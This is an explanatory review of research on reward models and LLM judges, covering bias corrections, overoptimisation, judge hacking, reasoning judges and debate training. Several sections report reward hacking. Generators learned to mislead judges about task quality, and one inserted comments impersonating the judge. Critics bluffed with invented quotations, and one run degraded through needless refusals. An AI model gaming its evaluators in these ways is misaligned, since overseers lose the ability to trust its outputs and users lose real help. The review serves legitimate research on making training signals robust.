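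For longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than tie. Razin and colleagues show that one training step changes the score of a new response by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. When the tokens match and their contexts are similar, the pair makes the new response more probable if the training response was preferred. When the tokens differ but are interchangeable, the pair can lower the score, because raising one word's probability takes some away from its synonyms. Training can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase of a preferred response.

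This bias is also learned, though the form of the score produces it. The same model could rank "sure" above "nope" with different weight values, but training doesn't lead to them.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained each of four small language models as an explicit and as an implicit reward model, using four responses that express agreement as preferred and four that express disagreement as rejected. Both kinds of reward model scored 100% on those responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, meaning they ranked disagreement above agreement nearly every time.

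With real data, the differences were smaller, and one reversed. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
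| Maths | Other maths problems, worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models trained on chat were ten points better than explicit ones at judging maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Their theory predicts only that explicit models should have no particular advantage when the subject changes.

On each of four sets of comparisons in *RM-Bench*, the implicit model also had higher average accuracy than the explicit one, by 2 to 5.3 percentage points. This advantage depended on dividing by the reference model's probabilities. Without that step, the implicit models scored lower than the explicit ones on all four sets. One likely reason is that every extra token makes a response less probable, so the raw probability favours short responses, and dividing by the reference probability removes much of that effect.

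Raising a response's score in an implicit model also makes the model more likely to write that response. Some researchers had therefore suggested that implicit models might be weaker because they have to learn to produce good answers, which is harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Their implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but never produced a correct route.

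### High scores for meaningless text

The responses so far were all readable, and most would look plausible to a hurried person. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for text that scores highly, whether or not it makes sense. They found meaningless text that Skywork-Reward-V2 with Llama 3.1 8B almost always scored above reference answers from GPT-5. This reward model has one of the highest scores in the *RM-Bench* table above.

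Random text scored far below the reference answers, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to nonsense in general. Its leakage would be close to zero for a generator that produced random text, and close to 100% for one that had learned to produce the particular nonsense that scores highly. A KL penalty makes ordinary training much less likely to produce the second kind of generator, because the reference model almost never generates such text, and the penalty for moving towards it would exceed most gains in score.

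## What happens when one bias is removed

Developers who know that a reward model favours long answers can try to remove only that preference. Several methods do this well on fixed tests. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a generator trained against the corrected model may drift towards another surface feature, and that a fixed test may not reveal the drift.

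### Four kinds of correction

The simplest correction adjusts the reward model's scores without changing the model. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Huang and colleagues fit a curve that predicts a response's score from its length, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one. Lamparth and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on *RewardBench* by an average of 2.93 percentage points across 33 reward models. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so it also removes points that long answers received for being more informative.

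Another approach gives the network two scoring layers, one for length and one for quality, and trains the quality score not to follow length. ODIN (2024) trains the generator on the quality score alone. ALBM (2025) also uses the length score, but gives it a weight that depends on the prompt, because some questions need long answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, a generator trained with ALBM won 37% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the other generator. In the same test, a generator trained with the ALBM developers' own version of ODIN won 28% and lost 31%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

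Both approaches require developers to name the unwanted feature in advance. Causal factorisation is meant to avoid this by separating what should determine the score from everything else. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal summary of a response into two parts and give the scoring layer only the first. They train a second network to predict people's preferences from the other part, and adjust the summary until those predictions fail. This pushes everything that predicts preferences into the first part. But if people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers, length also predicts their preferences, so nothing in this objective clearly forces it out of the score. Yang and colleagues still report that their reward model was less sensitive to length and flattery.

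Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reason that a good answer contains clues to the question, while padding and flattery would fit almost any question. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and use its error as an extra signal when training the reward model. The reward model's accuracy on *RewardBench* rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder alone picked the original answer over a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it seems to measure relevance rather than correctness. It can mislead on safety prompts, where a proper refusal looks off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the human label.

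Developers can also remove features inside the network without retraining it. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one with Markdown formatting and one without. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown and set them to zero during scoring. Accuracy on the Hard comparisons in *RM-Bench* rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models. Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the network's first few layers.

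Apart from the comparisons for ALBM and ODIN, all these figures come from fixed sets of responses.

### Subtracting one feature

Lamparth and colleagues describe the basic correction as a projection. A developer measures several traits of each response in a test set, such as its length L and how confident it sounds, C, and fits the reward model's score with a linear regression:

score = g_L · L + g_C · C + … + remainder

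The remainder is uncorrelated with every measured trait. The correction then subtracts the length term:

corrected score = score − g_L · L

If the developer repeats the regression on the same test set, the coefficient for length is exactly zero and the others are unchanged, so the correction passes this test by construction.

Training depends on how traits correlate in the generator's own outputs, and these correlations may differ from those in the test set. As an earlier section explained, training with a weak reward changes the average of any trait in proportion to its covariance with the score. If the traits are normally distributed and the score is linear, this holds exactly at any reward strength.

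Suppose the score is L + C, where L is length and C is confidence, both measured in standard deviations, and β = 1. Suppose also that longer answers from the reference model tend to be more hedged, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence. The reward for confidence raises average confidence by 1, but the reward for length lowers it by 0.5, so it rises by only 0.5. Correcting the length bias removes the offsetting effect, so average confidence rises by the full 1, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged.

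### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and the Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and trained the generator with four random seeds at each setting. Each run had 600 steps and a KL penalty with β = 0.02.

They then tested the generators on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA. For each open question, the generator also output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The table gives averages over the four runs.

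| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
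| Right answers changed to wrong after a challenge | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The separation measure is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

With the strongest length penalty, answers became shorter, slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Training without the penalty caused no such damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that hedging adds words and that reward models already score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty further encourages the generator to drop hedges.

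The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in calibration error came from the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, or whether the generators refused more questions. The 95% confidence interval for open-question accuracy under the strongest penalty was wide, from 29% to 52%.

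The strongest penalty may also have done more than cancel a bias. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit may have kept them from growing longer. The 4-point penalty returned answers to about their original length, with changes in accuracy and confidence too small to distinguish from chance. The clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers shorter than they were before training.

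The generators did not become significantly more likely to give in when challenged, although a length penalty might encourage flattery. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault, responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

### Identical test results, different generators

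Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from a fixed test set of responses can always catch such problems, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set.

Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy, and the true reward is accuracy alone. Each trait has a standard deviation of 1, and the three are uncorrelated in the test set. Subtracting length raises the correlation between score and true reward from 0.58 to 0.71, so the correction looks like a success.

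Four developers now each train a generator with this corrected reward model. Their test results are identical because they use the same test set, reward model and correction. But their reference models differ in how length correlates with the other two traits. With β = 1, removing length from the score subtracts each trait's correlation with length from that trait's average.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
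|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, rewarding length had been raising accuracy by accident, and the correction removed that benefit.

This example reverses one sign in the published proof, which works with either sign. In the published version, the two surface features are positively correlated, so the correction lowers the untargeted one. Lamparth and colleagues still count this decrease as substitution if the true reward doesn't rise, because they define the term more broadly than it sounds, to cover a change in either direction in an untargeted surface feature.

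The proof also relies on a test set that differs from the reference model's outputs. If the test responces come from the reference model and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the effect of training without training the model by weighting each response by exp(score/β). This works poorly when training leads to responses the reference model rarely writes.

Fixed tests can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models. The rank correlation between *RewardBench* accuracy and the quality of the resulting outputs was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size are high enough to help choose between reward models but not to establish that a particular correction worked.

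Tests that only compare rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings the same, but in training it has the same effect as doubling β. Corrections often change the spread of the scores, so a generator may behave differently even if the order of the responses hasn't changed.

### Two published corrections put to use

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published methods on five reward models. One was the curve subtraction described above. The other, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long responses from short ones to the same prompt, and removes it. A small language model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

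Across all prompts, the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and within a prompt the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the correlations within prompts, and how often a language-model judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the uncorrected one's, after adjusting for length.

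| Reward model | Original correlation | Curve subtracted | Direction removed | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
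| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. It made the selected answers significantly worse for two of the five reward models and better for two others. On school maths problems, it lowered the accuracy of the second model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction improved the results for four models and worsened them for the fifth.

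Most of the differences are small, and Fein and Lamparth helped develop the method that did better. The experiment can also be explained without the impossibility proof. A developer could have found the reversed preference on a fixed test set by calculating the correlation separately for each prompt.

### Testing on the generator's own outputs

As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose producing outputs with both the original reward model and the corrected one, then comparing the two sets. The developer measures the change in true reward and the change in each surface feature that the correction did not target. These two changes define the four outcomes in the earlier table, so measuring them is enough to tell the outcomes apart.

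The outputs can come from a short training run or best-of-n selection. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two reference models from different families. They also suggest reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction.

If the true reward falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the length term. If a smaller correction does better than none, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the length term probably carried useful information about quality.

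Measuring the true reward is the difficult part. In the experiment with the length penalty, a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no harm. Untracked features can also change. In another team's experiment with a length penalty, the generator's answers still got worse late in training, which the researchers traced to needless refusals. Comparing averages can miss a generator that becomes overconfident on some questions and too cautious on others.

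### What 30 published corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in reward models or in training on preferences. None reported all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it with another or overcorrecting.

In five of the 30, output quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 experiment above, and both methods also improved results for some reward models. In another, Singhal and colleagues tried to balance the training data so that longer responses no longer won more often. This lowered their WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On one dataset, a generator trained after balancing did worse than one trained normally, but on another it did better. The paper that introduced ALBM is also among the five, because the generator's answers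 got worse with the same kind of balancing, which it included for comparison.

Twelve other papers, including the one on ODIN, reported better outputs after the correction but did not track a full set of other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on output quality. The evidence from these 25 papers is therefore incomplete, which does not mean that their corrections failed. Many of the twelve may have succeeded, although several did not report uncertainty or tested only one generator.

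One of the thirteen does contain a clear side effect. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted training pairs to make a reward model less dependent on style. Its accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points on the Easy comparisons for harmless prompts that a model should answer. They traced the drop to the new weights, which had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful reply was preferred to a short refusal.

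## Larger judges and judges that reason

Developers can make a judge more capable instead of correcting its biases one at a time. They can use a larger network or have the judge write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Both changes usually make a judge more accurate on fixed tests, but they don't guarantee better results when a generator trains against the judge.

### A gold reward model and its smaller proxies

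To see where a judge goes wrong during training, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of responses, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a generator against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

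The gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, then

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score climbs and β how strongly the curve bends downwards. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

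Larger judges had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for each size. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size, so a larger judge postponed the decline but didn't speed up the early improvement.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data but stop being better beyond some length. On this account, larger proxies score unfamiliar responses more accurately. If a judge's score were just true quality plus random noise, selecting for high scores would select partly for noise, so quality would rise less than the score. But quality would never fall if both it and the noise were normally distributed.

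Extra capacity also needs enough data to be useful. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. At every proxy size, the highest gold gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

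Aouad and colleagues also prove that every judge, however large, faces this kind of limit in a simplified model where the quality of each response is independent of the others. That assumption removes the main advantage of a large pretrained network, which can use what it already knows to assess responses unlike any in the comparisons. The theorem therefore limits only what a judge can learn from the comparisons alone. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain, since a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well.

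### When only the judge's score improves

In the 2022 experiments, training helped before it did harm. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found almost no initial benefit on grade-school mathematics. The generators were two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges were ready-made language models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say immediately whether the final answer was right. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no", and there was no KL penalty.

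The table shows results for the smaller generator, which answered 33% of 200 held-out problems correctly before this training. Initial discrimination is the chance that the judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one before training. Depth of failure is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The leakage figures are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates. They are minimums because a judge may also reject some correct answers.

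| Judge | Initial discrimination | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after | Leakage after, at least | Depth of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 0.76 | 62%, 100% | 2% | 98% | 0.99 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 59%, 94% | 21% | 78% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 60%, 91% | 11% | 88% | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 60%, 88% | 30% | 66% | 0.67 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 68%, 100% | 9% | 91% | 0.98 |
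| Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 57%, 91% | 25% | 73% | 0.82 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 47%, 58% | 33% | 43% | 0.37 |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. Across all 12 pairings of generator and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level, about the size of the sampling error. Within each family, the larger judge failed less deeply. Across families, size was a poor guide, and depth of failure ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Initial discrimination was a better guide, and its rank correlation with depth of failure was −0.69 over the 12 pairings (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14).

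The training method might have caused the lack of improvement, so Wang repeated the training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger generator's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems, so its earlier lack of improvement was due to the judges. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change, and might not have improved under any reward in so few steps. But its accuracy didn't collapse when the reward was correct, so the judges caused the falls to 2% and 9%.

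The wrong answers that passed were ordinary, fluent solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the strongest in its family, accepted this solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

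Among 220 accepted answers that the study examined, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127), followed by a miscalculation (54) and a misread quantity (28). In 11 of the 12 pairings, the wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than those the judge rejected, so padding didn't explain the judges' mistakes.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the generator

A judge may fail because it is weak, or because the generator is too strong for it. The difference matters to a developer who plans to keep the same judge while the generator improves. A good judge should remain useful for longer if its performance depends mostly on its own ability. If its performance depends mostly on its lead over the generator, the developer will need to replace it as the generator catches up.

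Wang planned two comparisons to test this. In the first, the smaller generator was trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger generator against the 7-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger lead over its generator, in both size and measured skill. If that lead were decisive, this judge should have lasted at least as long as the other, but its depth of failure reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. The second comparison gave a similar result.

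These comparisons suggest that the lead alone doesn't determine the pace, but they don't settle the question. The measure of the lead is calculated partly from the judge's initial discrimination, so the two are closely related, and 12 pairings are too few to separate their effects statistically. All the models were small, and each pairing had only two to four training runs.

Only one judge was smaller than its generator, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it solved about as many problems as the generator did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the generator, which is the situation that methods such as debate are meant to address. At the start, this judge was about as good as Llama 3B at telling the same generator's right answers from its wrong ones, but its depth of failure was 0.98, against 0.80 for Llama 3B. Initial discrimination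 therefore doesn't fully predict depth of failure either.

Other experiments have varied the generator while keeping the judge fixed. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested generators with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images, some of which the generator was supposed to refuse. The reward scored only the form of a response and strongly favoured refusals. The share of responses that exploited the reward fell from 42.6% for the smallest generator to 18.3% for the largest.

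A larger generator didn't exploit the reward more often, but its size didn't make up for a bad reward. Training made even the 32-billion-parameter generator's responses worse in 54.9% of comparisons. That share fell to 26.4% when the reward also depended on keywords from a correct answer. Another language model, not people, made the judgments in these experiments.

### Judges that reason before they score

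Wang's judges had to answer immediately, without writing out any calculations. A *reasoning judge* writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared reasoning judges with judges that gave only a score. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which rated responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its ratings. The reasoning judges were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores.

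Judges with and without reasoning scored similarly on a fixed test. On a measure of agreement with the gold judge where 100 is perfect, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8. The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 85.9 and 89.3.

The difference was much larger when the researchers trained generators against them. Every generator trained against a judge that didn't reason ended with high scores from that judge and low scores from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the decline in gold scores and allowed a higher peak, as in the 2022 experiments, but none prevented the decline, and neither did a KL penalty. With the two reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced far better gold scores than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, although it agreed with the gold judge slightly less on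 the fixed test.

Those gold scores were misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a generator based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that misled the gold judge about the task and the quality of the response. They saw this pattern in more than 100 outputs. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but this did not work.

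The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this generator's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That placed the generator above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold for generators able to manipulate a judge. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, but the generator here did it with 8 billion parameters.

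#### Where the advantage came from

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning was essential. When Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge only to match scores, its agreement on the fixed test barely fell, from 85.9 to 85.1. But generators trained against it scored poorly with the gold judge, as did generators trained against judges that didn't reason. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote an average of 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than one that averaged 200, and the judge that averaged almost 1,000 gave the best results.

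A judge that imitates another's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, in which case a generator that learns to mislead the copy would mislead the original as well. The high gold scores would then reflect the similarity between the two judges, and we still wouldn't know how good the generator is. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

In another experiment, generators usually did worse when trained against judges that reason. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the generator reached a higher gold rating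 when trained against the verdict-only judge. When judge and generator both had 4 billion parameters, the rating peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge, while with the reasoning judge it peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. Some versions of the reasoning judge saved partway through its training were less accurate than the final version but trained better generators.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The gold judge in the story experiment gave verdicts without reasons, so the reasoning judges had no reasoning to imitate. They learned only from whether their verdicts were right, which is close to the method that failed for Liu and colleagues. The verdict-only judges also had the same format as the gold judge and may have shared more of its weaknesses. Raychev and colleagues caution that their two types of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, and that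 a smaller test with another gold judge was inconclusive.

Judge size had a clearer effect than reasoning in the experiment. When the generator had 4 billion parameters, verdict-only judges larger than the generator brought further improvement.

### What capacity buys, and why fixed tests miss it

In these experiments, larger judges were harder to fool and usually allowed more useful training before the gold score declined, but they didn't prevent the decline. Reasoning sometimes helped much more than size, but the best scores came from outputs that misled the gold judge too. Developers can't use a judge's accuracy on a fixed test to work out how much useful training it allows, partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally.

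Suppose two judges each misjudge 1% of a generator's responses. One gives low scores to some good responses, while the other gives its highest score to one type of bad response. If each judge picks the response it scores highest out of 100 candidates, the first loses almost nothing, because plenty of good candidates remain. The second picks a bad response whenever the pool contains one of that type, which happens 63% of the time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops measures of accuracy that give more weight to mistakes that harm training. These measures usually predict the trained generator's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

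As with leakage, the harm also depends on the generator. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge built to accept every answer whose final result was not in a box. Generators began to exploit this flaw after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. But one generator produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is that the reply has a bulleted list. A fixed test would count this verdict as correct, but a generator trained against the judge could raise its score by adding lists.

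Lai and colleagues compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and the larger RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A generator trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's.

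The researchers then trained new judges that earned a reward only if both the verdict and the reasons were right. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons was 29%, compared with 47% when training rewarded only the verdict. The new judges also produced better generators. These results support the explanation, but a judge's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict. Also, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

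*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores were a good guide to which reward models would do well in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it found high accuracy necessary but not sufficient, because the results also depended on the training setup. It advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own system instead of downloading the model.

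## Critics, rubrics and tests as help for a judge

Critics, checklists and software tests help a judge that can't assess an output as a whole by giving it smaller questions that it may be able to answer. Someone who can't follow a long proof may be able to check one line, and a customer who can't read code can see whether a program gives the right answer for one input.

A critic can help the judge that only compares bracket totals, for example, by pointing to one position at which closings outnumber openings. The judge can confirm the error by counting up to that position. Every unbalanced string that this judge would accept on its own has such a position, so a critic that always finds one reduces leakage to zero. A dishonest critic can't make the judge reject a balanced string, because no balanced string has such a position and the judge does its own counting.

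A critic can even close a representation gap. With round and curly brackets, no fixed set of counters is enough to check the nesting. Suppose, though, that a critic points to one opening bracket. The judge starts a counter there, adding 1 for each opening bracket of either kind and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The bracket that brings the count back to zero is the partner. In `({)}`, the first bracket is round and its partner is curly, so the string is wrong. (If the count never returns to zero, the string is unbalanced anyway.)

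The critic still has to find the error. Suppose it picked a random bracket in a string of 20 round brackets, and the judge counted up to just before and just after that bracket. Together they would catch 55% of unbalanced strings chosen uniformly at random, and leakage would fall only from 91% to 82%.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In mathematics, a critic's objection is a piece of text, and the judge has to decide whether to believe it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such objections help during reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the reward. A generator solved competition-style problems, a critic wrote an objection to each solution, and a judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the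 generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both roles and learned from each. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
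|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic produced a 2-point gain, closing about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. This result comes from four runs with a critic and three without. The statistical test overstates how certain the gain is because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

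The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

The generator trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its responses did this by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator trained with a critic did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts.

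#### The critic can exploit the judge too

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer objections and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

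In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the generator's first answer after training. They therefore accept a critic that exaggerates or lies, as long as the generator learns to answer correctly. They were still unhappy with the critic's writing, which included bold text, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

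The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge became unreliable fastest on its own, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the generator could also reply to the critic. With this extra round, the generator became almost as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and a single objection. An extra round did not help the stronger judge.

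The weakened judge did not get better arguments. The critic's arguments were mostly bluffs, with invented quotations and false claims that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator's replies contained accusations and text in all capitals. The judge paid more attention to mathematical details in these longer debates, but Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why debate keeps a judge reliable.

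Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy. The generator could already solve most of them, which they think led Wells and colleagues to limit the generator's reasoning to 768 tokens.

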